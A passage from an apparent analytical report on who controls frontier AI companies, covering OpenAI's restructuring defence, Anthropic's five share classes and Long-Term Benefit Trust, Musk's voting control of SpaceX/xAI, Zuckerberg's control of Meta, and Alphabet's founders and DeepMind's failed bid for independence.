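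The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and his company argue that OpenAI and Microsoft restrained rivals, for example by limiting which competitors OpenAI's investors could fund. In June the judge expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has also made counterclaims. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired judge, to mediate the whole dispute, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported. If the parties settle, it could be that no court ever rules on whether the conversion was lawful.

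Even so, the trial put OpenAI's leaders under oath in public, which no regulator had done. Their testimony revealed the sizes of Brockman's and Sutskever's current stakes.

### OpenAI's defence, and the postponed listing

OpenAI defends its structure mainly on grounds of cost. It says its founders started with no product or business model in mind and did not foresee needing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. At trial, its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind. OpenAI's accounts support the claim about cost. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, so the $1 billion that donors pledged in 2015 would have covered about 19 days of that spending. Its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, and its operating loss was $20.92 billion.

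A charity funded by donations could not have built what OpenAI has built. This justifies selling shares to investors, and perhaps lifting the profit caps, if investors would not have supplied as much money with the caps in place. It is a weaker justification for giving a $30 billion stake to a founder who invested nothing, although start-ups commonly pay their founders in shares. The argument also depends on OpenAI having needed to be at the frontier, which many of its critics would dispute.

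Brockman answered in court that the conversion had created "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history". Measured by assets, that is at least close to true. But the Foundation's wealth depends on what investors will pay for OpenAI's shares, and the public has so far received only a small fraction of it in grants.

In early 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list its shares later that year. Some shareholders privately questioned whether Altman should lead a public company and suggested Taylor as a successor, according to the Journal's April report. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said safety had to come first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and EconoTimes reported that the quarter was running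 nearly 20% below internal projections.

Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would remind prospective investors that the mission comes first, and that if the share price drops as a result, "then it falls". As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, the new shareholders will have no power to appoint directors who disagree. But a listing would let staff and early investors sell their shares on the open market, and the share price would publicly reflect how investors valued every decision to hold a model back.

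## Anthropic: seven founders, a trust and a stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in early 2021. Anthropic has never had a charity as its parent. A trust elects most of its directors, and the founders have held a majority of the votes on almost everything else since the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Each founder kept stock worth about $20 billion at the offer price and has promised to give away 80% of their stake.

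### Leaving one laboratory to start another

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president for research. According to TIME, he wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. His sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. The other founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the group's departure from OpenAI to disagreements over AI safety.

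Anthropic's outside lawyers gave a fuller account of the founders' thinking in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They wrote that the founders believe AI may soon become immensely powerful. People who believe this could also campaign against such systems or study them at a university. Very few people who worry about AI would be both worried enough to leave OpenAI and confident enough in their own judgement to build the same technology. The seven founders were, and they reasoned that a careful builder improves the race.

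Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that he is "often referred to as a co-founder", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. But he is not in the group that holds the founders' votes. Anthropic said it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder, Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

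### The investors and their gains

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was among the first backers (AskHoma, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*). The first funding round, in May 2021, raised about $124.6 million, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024). Before it collapsed, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought a stake of about 8%. Its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). Even if later share issues had reduced that stake to 2% of the company, it would have been worth about $22 billion at the listing.

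Training larger models soon cost more than early backers could supply. By mid-2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and TIME asked whether its structure could withstand pressure from such large companies. By Augment's count, Amazon has since committed up to $33 billion, some of it conditional on milestones. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

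Several of these investors also sell computing power or chips. In the November 2025 deal, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, six times the maximum Microsoft would invest. Anthropic has also committed $111 billion to Google's cloud service, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quoted. These investors can earn money from Anthropic's spending even if their shares in the company do badly.

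Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $350 billion that November and $965 billion in May 2026. Investors in the May round put in $65 billion at $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later split, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). At the $83 offer price, less than six months later, they had a paper gain of about $27 billion.

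The gains of Amazon, Google and the other business partners are harder to calculate, but share counts allow a rough estimate. These partners mainly hold non-voting stock. Of the roughly 13.2 billion shares after the listing, about 7.4 billion seem to have been ordinary voting shares. Subtracting those and the 0.85 billion that Anthropic set aside for charity leaves about 5 billion shares, worth roughly $400 billion at the offer price. Augment cites a Fortune estimate that rising Anthropic valuations produced about half of Amazon's and Google's recent profit gains from AI.

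### What the founders own

Anthropic (2026) announced that the company sold shares at $83 each and that existing holders sold another 23,648,646 at the same price. Those existing holders were all founders, who each sold 3,378,378 shares, roughly one in 70 of those they held, for about $280 million before tax. The company raised much more than the founders did. Including the underwriters' extra allotment, the offering came to 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), worth about $93.5 billion. A private sale to suppliers on the same terms raised another $26 billion, according to Freedom Bunker.

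Amodei kept 237.3 million shares, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price. Brown, the largest holder of the seven founders, kept 240.8 million, worth $20 billion. These counts, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, include a small number of options and restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. By 4 December the stock was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, so each holding was worth nearly $29 billion.

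Amodei has said that the founders split the company fairly evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Before the sale he held slightly fewer shares than any of the other six founders, not counting some shares that he votes but charitable funds own. At OpenAI, by contrast, Brockman has almost $30 billion of stock and Altman received none.

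The prospectus put Amodei's stake before the listing at 3.6%, while other reports have put a founder's stake at about 1.4%. Both can be right, because they express the same holding as a percentage of different totals. The 3.6% is based on the roughly 6.7 billion Class A shares, which are the ordinary voting stock. That total excludes the non-voting stock that Amazon, Google and others hold.

The lower figure is most likely a percentage of the fully diluted total, which counts shares that might be issued as well as those that exist. After the listing, this total was about 18.1 billion: 13.2 billion existing shares, 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion restricted stock units and 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants. Without the shares that Anthropic had just issued, it was about 16.8 billion, and 240 million is 1.4% of that. At the same $83 price, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion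 counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion counting the fully diluted total. A founder's shares are worth their number multiplied by the price, whichever percentage is used.

### Promises to give it away

If all seven founders keep their pledge, they will give away stock worth about $111 billion at the offer price, and each will still have about $4 billion. The pledge is voluntary and revocable, and each founder can choose which causes to support.

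According to the prospectus, Amodei can vote 4.6 million Anthropic shares held in charitable accounts called donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership, takes any tax deduction at once, and recommends grants later. If Amodei donated these shares, he has given away about $384 million, just under 2% of his stake, though the money may not have reached a working charity yet.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's equity at the end of 2025. They have no votes, so the fund cannot restrain the company as the Foundation is supposed to restrain OpenAI. But because the fund has no part in decisions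 about releasing models, it avoids the Foundation's conflict between protecting the public and protecting its own endowment.

Anthropic also matches some of its employees' donations of shares. Together, these promises cover far more money than the OpenAI Foundation has committed to spend. The people who made the money will also largely decide where it goes. The seven founders, who have similar training and worries, may choose well, but people whose jobs or safety depend on AI have no vote on whether the money goes to medical research, AI safety or compensation for workers.

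### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, describes five kinds of common stock, but only two carry a claim on the company's value.

| Class | Holders | Share in the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, and the Public Benefit Fund | Yes, equal to Class A | None, except where the law requires |
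| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (a single share) | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic told prospective buyers that they generally could not affect any vote or board election "regardless of how they vote".

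Class N shares give Amazon and Google no votes, which addresses part of the concern TIME raised in 2024. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share, which does carry a vote, when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. As the partners sell, the same 49.9% will be split among more voting shares, and each one will count for slightly less.

Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust's share has no expiry date. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

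Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) said that the trust's power to appoint directors would grow in stages until it covered a majority of board seats. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes in a review of the trust's influence that it reached this majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they appoint may have one. Narasimhan holds 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the offer price. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Christopher Liddell, a former White House official who holds far fewer shares.

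Class F carries a voting block of 50.1%, which new share issues cannot dilute. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it. Any four of the seven can direct the block, so the Amodeis need two allies. If no majority of the founders agrees, the block is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, two oppose it and two abstain, while 70% of Class A votes are in favour. The block then also splits 70 to 30, and the public in effect decides.

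With their ordinary shares included, the founders have about 61% of the general vote and own about 13% of the company. Lichtenberg reported that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still take part in the Class F vote. This removes one reason to break the 80% pledge, since founders in most companies lose control as they give their stock away.

According to thezvi, employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An engineer who has pledged 100,000 shares would therefore have about ten times as many of these votes as one who has pledged 10,000, regardless of what else they own. The employees with the most votes will tend to be early staff who have large share grants and are committed to giving. They will not personally profit from the pledged shares, although they may want their favourite charities to benefit.

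### If the trust wanted a new chief executive

If the trustees wanted to remove Amodei for taking unacceptable risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, who form a majority of the board and could vote him out. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others who were willing.

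The founders could not stop this with Class F alone, because that share has no vote on the trust's directors. But founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. Employees vote through Class E on matters that Popular AI (2026) calls "specified protections" in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. So the trust would prevail if the employees stayed neutral or agreed with it. If most staff votes went to Amodei and the other founders also backed him, the trust would probably lose.

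Before the listing, investors held this power. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, under terms that Anthropic had not published. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an academic paper's finding that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The authors still thought Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's. Moving the override to founders and staff protects the trust from Amazon, Google and the stock market, but it also lets founders and staff overrule the trustees who are supposed to judge their conduct.

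Employees had great power over such decisions even without Class E. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, worried investors and customers asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Anthropic's directors do have to weigh shareholders' interests, which OpenAI's did not. But an Anthropic board that dismissed a popular chief executive without explanation would face the same threat of mass resignation. Class E at least gives staff a formal way to object without threatening to leave, and the trustees would know in advance that they had to convince the staff.

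### If shareholders objected to a costly safety decision

Suppose Anthropic holds back a model for six months because of a safety problem, and the share price falls by a third. Shareholders propose that the company release the model, and nominate their own board candidates. Even if every outside holder of Class A stock votes with them, they have about 39% of the vote and lose as long as four founders support the delay. If the other three founders joined them, they would still have only about 44%, because each founder's own shares carry about 1.6% of the vote.

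The shareholders could also sue, but Delaware holds the directors of a public benefit corporation to a lenient standard. Anthropic has also warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anyone who bought at the listing would therefore find it hard to claim they did not know of this risk.

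Selling is the shareholders' most effective response. A lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock, so a long delay could lead researchers to leave. But Anthropic can afford to wait for a while. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised anything from the listing.

The founders could just as easily outvote shareholders who wanted Anthropic to be more cautious. If a pension fund believed that Anthropic was about to release something dangerous and persuaded every other outside investor, together they would still have only about 39% of the votes. Only the trust could then act against the founders' wishes, and only through the directors it elects.

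### When the founders leave

Class F has no time limit, but it ends, along with Class E, once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each time a founder leaves, fewer founders control the same 50.1%. When three remain, any two of them can direct that 50.1%.

After Class F ends, the Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board will be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, so shareholders can replace only some of their directors each year. Companies once used this arrangement widely to discourage hostile takeovers. The trust will have the most power after the people who created it have gone, because it will still choose the majority of directors, and founders and employees will have lost the special votes that let them overrule it.

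This could be decades away. The founders are in mid-career and have stayed together for more than five years. If AI advances as quickly as Amodei expects, the company will make its most dangerous decisions while the founders are still in charge.

### Protection from investors

Anthropic argues that Class F is needed because shareholders will sometimes want the company to take risks that the public should not bear, and someone must be able to refuse. The company calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Because they divided the company evenly, none of them had a large enough stake to resist public shareholders without special votes. Class F gives them no extra money, and it spreads control among seven people, whereas many technology companies leave it with one.

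Evidence from other companies suggests that this kind of control need not hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that technology companies listing with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap probably overstates the benefit of founder control, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it. The figures also measure only shareholder returns, so they don't show whether founders with secure control take more care with other people's safety.

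Anthropic added the founders' control late. The first of its seven draft prospectuses had no founder share and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In September 2026 the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, as The Information first reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders were understandably worried about what public investors would do with the seats that the trust does not fill, but they chose to give those votes to themselves when they could have given them to the trust or to another body without a financial stake.

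Critics object that the founders now answer mainly to one another. Four of them can decide any general vote, and the founders are close colleagues, including two siblings. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board's nominating and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work but exempts companies with a controlling holder. The audit and pay committees do consist entirely of independent directors, as Financial Express pointed out, so the founders do not set their own pay.

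Under Bovens's definition, the trust is the most plausible forum for holding them to account. Its trustees can advise management, form a judgement and impose consequences by changing the board. But nobody outside the company knows whether they would use that power. They have never publicly removed a director or overruled the founders, and thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. They might therefore find it harder to recognise a dangerous training run than a dishonest executive.

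Anthropic also faces commercial pressure that no share structure can remove. thezvi estimates that it has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Most of its cloud contracts are noncancelable, so the company would still have to pay Google and Amazon if its founders voted to slow down. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus presents using AI to speed up AI development as essential to keeping up with rivals, and the company will not slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does too.

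## SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet: AI under controlling shareholders

Anthropic's founders need four of their seven votes to outvote public shareholders. At SpaceX and Meta, one person can outvote them alone, and at Alphabet, two people can do so together. All four men were already very rich when they entered frontier AI, and each controlled a large company that could help pay for it.

The voting figures below are from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Meta (2026) and Alphabet (2026). Musk's and Zuckerberg's shares of the value follow from the share counts in the same documents. The figure for Page and Brin is from a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

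| Controlling shareholder | Company | Share of the value | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, June 2026 | About 46%, or 40% without shares he has yet to earn | 82.3% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, April 2026 | About 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Alphabet, April 2026 | Less than 11% together | 52.7% together |

### From a call for a pause to a rocket company

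In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He had incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it in July. He said then that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so he would build it himself.

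The two positions are compatible, since supporting a pause that binds everyone doesn't commit someone to stopping alone. But a six-month halt would also have helped a new company catch up. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, failed to get control of it, and would later sue it. At xAI he had no co-founder with comparable power. He also owned Twitter, which he had bought for $44 billion in October 2022 and soon renamed X. It could supply xAI with training text and an audience.

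xAI took over X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX treats both deals in its accounts as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. People who had invested in rockets and satellites now owned part of an AI laboratory that was losing money. According to Reuters, the combined company went from a profit of $791 million in 2024 to a loss of $4.94 billion in 2025. Capital spending on AI more than doubled to $12.7 billion, nearly three times the operating profit of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

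SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 at $135 each and raised $75 billion, as Asianet Newsable reported. Fortune (2026) calculated that SpaceX had already committed more than three quarters of the proceeds, partly to repay debts to X's and xAI's backers, leaving less than $18 billion for the AI expansion.

### What Musk owns and what he can vote

Reports of Musk's voting power range from 79% to 85%. The 79% figure, in The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), dates from April, and SpaceX's June filing superseded it. Semafor's 85% figure describes his position before the listing and counts 350 million shares that he had options to buy but had not bought. Excluding those options and including the newly sold shares, he had 82.4% of the votes. That fell to 82.3% when the banks running the sale used their right to buy extra shares,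 as SpaceX announced.

Musk's economic stake also depends on whether his restricted shares are counted. He holds about 6.07 billion of SpaceX's 13.16 billion shares, or 46%, including 1.3 billion restricted shares that he will keep only if the company meets certain targets. Excluding those from both totals, his stake is about 40%, worth roughly $640 billion at the offer price. His salary is $54,080 a year.

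In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion restricted shares in 15 instalments, each tied to a company market value between $500 billion and $7.5 trillion. He earns none of them until SpaceX has also established a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. A second award of 302 million shares requires data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, along with market values of up to $6.6 trillion. Both awards require him to stay at the company, and neither depends on the safety of its AI systems.

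Musk may never earn these shares, but he can vote them now. They carry about a fifth of all the votes in SpaceX. He would still have about 78% without them, so they did not give him control, though they could help him keep it.

The space computing award replaced an earlier one from xAI, which promised Musk shares with one vote each as the company's valuation rose. He had already received 25 million of those shares, worth $3.4 billion at the later offer price. SpaceX cancelled them and the rest of the award, and gave him about the same total number of restricted shares with ten votes each. He gained about three billion votes but gave up stock he had already earned, and he might never earn the new shares. Semafor noted that he had previously complained of having too little say at Tesla. Control seems to be a large part of the private return, at least for Musk.

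### Removing or suing the chief executive

Only holders of a majority of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Musk owns 91.6% of these shares. Class B holders also elect five of the eight directors.

Musk could keep this power with a much smaller stake. A Class B share loses its extra votes when its owner sells it to an outsider, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities connected with them. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. Once a 366-day ban on selling ends, Musk could sell every share he has earned and still have nearly three quarters of Class B, because he would keep the votes attached to the Mars and space computing awards. He would no longer have a majority in general votes, but he would still choose most of the board, and nobody could dismiss him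 without his consent. At Anthropic, by contrast, the founders lose their special votes once fewer than three of them remain.

Shareholders who wanted to sue on SpaceX's behalf would need 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Ordinary Delaware companies set no minimum. A shareholder who had owned nine Tesla shares was able to take Musk's $56 billion pay award there to trial in Delaware, and a judge cancelled the award in January 2024. The state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after the judge's ruling.

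The company's bylaws require almost all shareholder disputes to go to the Texas Business Court, or to arbitration if that court cannot hear them. Shareholders give up the right to a jury and generally cannot sue as a group. To win a case against a director over a business decision, they must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

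Valor Equity Partners, which holds about 3.8%, is one investor with more than 3%, but it has little reason to sue. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board and on the committee that oversees executive pay. Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI under three agreements worth about $20.2 billion in total.

To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must own $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, hold it for six months, and solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% of the votes combined, so none of them can meet the last condition without asking Musk for support.

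The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to most of this in its letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end the unequal votes within seven years. It also criticised a clause that lets directors take some business opportunities elsewhere without offering them to SpaceX, which matters because Musk runs several companies that trade with one another. Musk still controlled SpaceX when it listed, three days after the date of the letter.

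Courts and regulators can still act against Musk. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, made him pay $20 million and give up Tesla's chairmanship for three years over posts about taking the company private. In March 2026 a jury found that he had broken securities law with two statements he made while buying Twitter, a verdict he has challenged. Both cases were about misleading investors, not about how he builds AI.

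### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

Zuckerberg started Facebook, now Meta, in 2004 and has controlled it ever since. The company earned $60.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $201 billion, nearly all from advertising. He takes a salary of $1, though Meta spent another $25.1 million on him in 2025, mostly for security and private flights. He gains far more from his shares, which were worth about $230 billion based on the $1.7 trillion market value Reuters reported for Meta in April 2026.

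In June 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models had a disappointing reception, Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the laboratory. It also made some very large offers to researchers at competing firms. The laboratory had released its first model by April 2026, when Zuckerberg said that the company was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026).

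Zuckerberg could commit Meta to building superintelligence without anyone else's approval. Other shareholders could sell their stock but could not elect a different board. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders had to negotiate with two attorneys general to change their company's structure, and Anthropic's founders had to ask existing shareholders for their special votes.

Meta's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals at the annual meeting in May 2026. The board opposed all ten, and none passed. According to *Meta AGM Results*, a proposal to give all shares equal votes received 26.5%, and a request for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI received 10.2%. A proposal about data protection and AI chatbots received 6.6%, and one about child safety and executive pay received 3.4%.

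Zuckerberg overruled Meta's other owners on equal voting rights. He cast about 3.4 billion of the 5.2 billion votes present, going by the attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed after the meeting, and more than three quarters of the remaining votes were for equal rights. Supporters of the same idea, quoted in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, put the outside vote in favour at 84% in 2024.

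Only about a tenth of the outside votes supported the child safety proposal, so it would have failed even if every share had carried one vote. A 2025 proposal about hatred on Meta's platforms won more than 46% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg, according to ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), but this was still short of a majority. Investors may have disliked the wording of these proposals, thought them a matter for management, or cared more about profit. Equal votes would make Zuckerberg answer to other shareholders, but they might not ask him to do much for children.

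### A restraint from the courts

Three months after the meeting, Meta accepted new rules for teenagers to end a lawsuit. In 2023, a total of 29 states had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and of hiding what it knew about the risks. They also alleged that it had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta denied the allegations. The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026, and Zuckerberg was listed as an expected witness when the two sides settled in its second week.

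NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports a maximum payment of $17 billion, while Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports $18 billion. Of the larger sum, about $12.7 billion goes to the states regardless of what other companies do. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) reports that the other $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar measures and payments. The agreement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

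The $12.7 billion is modest for a company of Meta's size. If Meta pays it evenly over ten years, the annual cost is about 2% of its 2025 profit. Meta's share price rose about 1% on the day. Florida's attorney general, who refused to join, called the payments "peanuts".

The changes to the product are more substantial. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must stop showing how many likes a minor's posts receive. It must also hire an independent auditor who has wide access to its information and can speak directly to the attorneys general. This comes much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a shareholder vote does, because the states could demand evidence, put executives on the witness stand and impose consequences regardless of Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes.

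The settlement also lowers the two-hour limit to one hour, but only if Meta's main rivals, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, agree to similar steps. This kind of condition might be useful for AI, because developers who say they would slow down if everyone else did could sign a similar agreement.

But the states sued under existing consumer protection and children's privacy laws, over products that had been in use for years, and needed three more years to get a result. Courts handle repeated harm to many people much better than they handle a single disaster. If a company released an AI model that caused irreversible damage, a lawsuit could at most compensate some of the survivors.

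### Page and Brin's votes

Page and Brin founded Google in 1998. They gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in December 2019 but remain directors. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so they control the company when they agree.

Brin owns about 719 million Alphabet shares, counting his voting stock and the non-voting shares listed in FinancialReports' *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026). Together they were worth about $240 billion at the share price in early February 2026.

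Alphabet can pay its staff and raise money with little effect on the founders' votes. It grants employees Class C stock, which has no votes, and had promised them about 281 million such shares at the end of 2025. After Alphabet sold new stock to investors in 2026, the Class B shares, which have ten votes each and are mostly owned by Page and Brin, still had 58.83% of the votes.

### DeepMind's sale and its failed bid for independence

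Google bought much of its expertise in frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in policy and social enterprise. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence at a time when few companies took the idea seriously. Musk was an early backer. Luke Nosek, now a SpaceX director elected by the company's Class B shareholders, sat on DeepMind's board.

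In January 2014 DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million. The sale gave them computing power and freed Hassabis from constant fundraising. It also made DeepMind a subsidiary, so they asked for safeguards. Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee its use of AI.

Google never published the board's membership or any decision it made. According to press accounts, the board met in 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, and Musk was a member. The meeting apparently did not reassure Musk, who helped found OpenAI a few months later as a counterweight to Google.

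The founders then spent several years trying to get a separate legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought a structure like those of nonprofit groups, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. It had paid for years of research and wanted to use the results. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts in that year's accounts.

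DeepMind had very little to bargain with. Its founders had sold their shares, and no court or attorney general could enforce the promises for the public. OpenAI's nonprofit at least kept a special class of stock and got its commitments in a signed agreement with a state official. DeepMind's staff could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but no company was publicly offering to hire all of them.

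In April 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. DeepMind gained influence inside Google but lost most of its remaining independence. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. He may have changed his mind on the merits, but he was also explaining his employer's policy, and outsiders cannot tell how much that affected what he wrote.

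Legg still works at Google DeepMind. Suleyman left Google in 2022 to co-found another AI company and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. In March 2026 Microsoft gave that job to someone else, and Suleyman moved to working on the company's new models and superintelligence.

### An employee and an owner

Hassabis probably has more influence over frontier AI than almost any other scientist, but he reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, who could overrule or replace him if he refused to release a model. Hassabis could then resign and explain why in public, which would embarrass Google and might persuade some of his colleagues to follow him.

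Pichai is an employee too, with less than 1% of the votes. Alphabet's directors can dismiss him, and Page and Brin together can replace the directors. His stock awards depend partly on how Alphabet's shares perform against those of other large companies. Shares worth $336 million vested for him in 2025. If the board had dismissed him without cause at the end of that year, he would have received about $450 million in stock, so losing his job would have hurt his pride and influence much more than his standard of living.

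Musk and Zuckerberg have no separate chief executive like Pichai above them. A head of research at xAI or Meta who objected to a release could appeal to the board, but the controlling shareholder chairs the board and can replace most or all of its members, so the objector would have to persuade him. An objector at Alphabet has a few more people to appeal to, including Pichai, the independent directors and two founders who might disagree with each other.

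This difference may be smaller in practice. Page and Brin are not known to have stopped an AI release, and all three companies are trying to build the most capable models as fast as they can. An employed chief executive who fell behind competitors might also fear dismissal more than a founder would, and take more risks to catch up.

### Do founders with secure control do better?

Supporters of founder control argue that good ideas can take longer to pay off than investors are willing to wait. DeepMind is a fair example. Google kept funding it through years of losses, and its work on predicting protein shapes won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Shareholders focused only on the next few quarters might have closed it or cut its budget.

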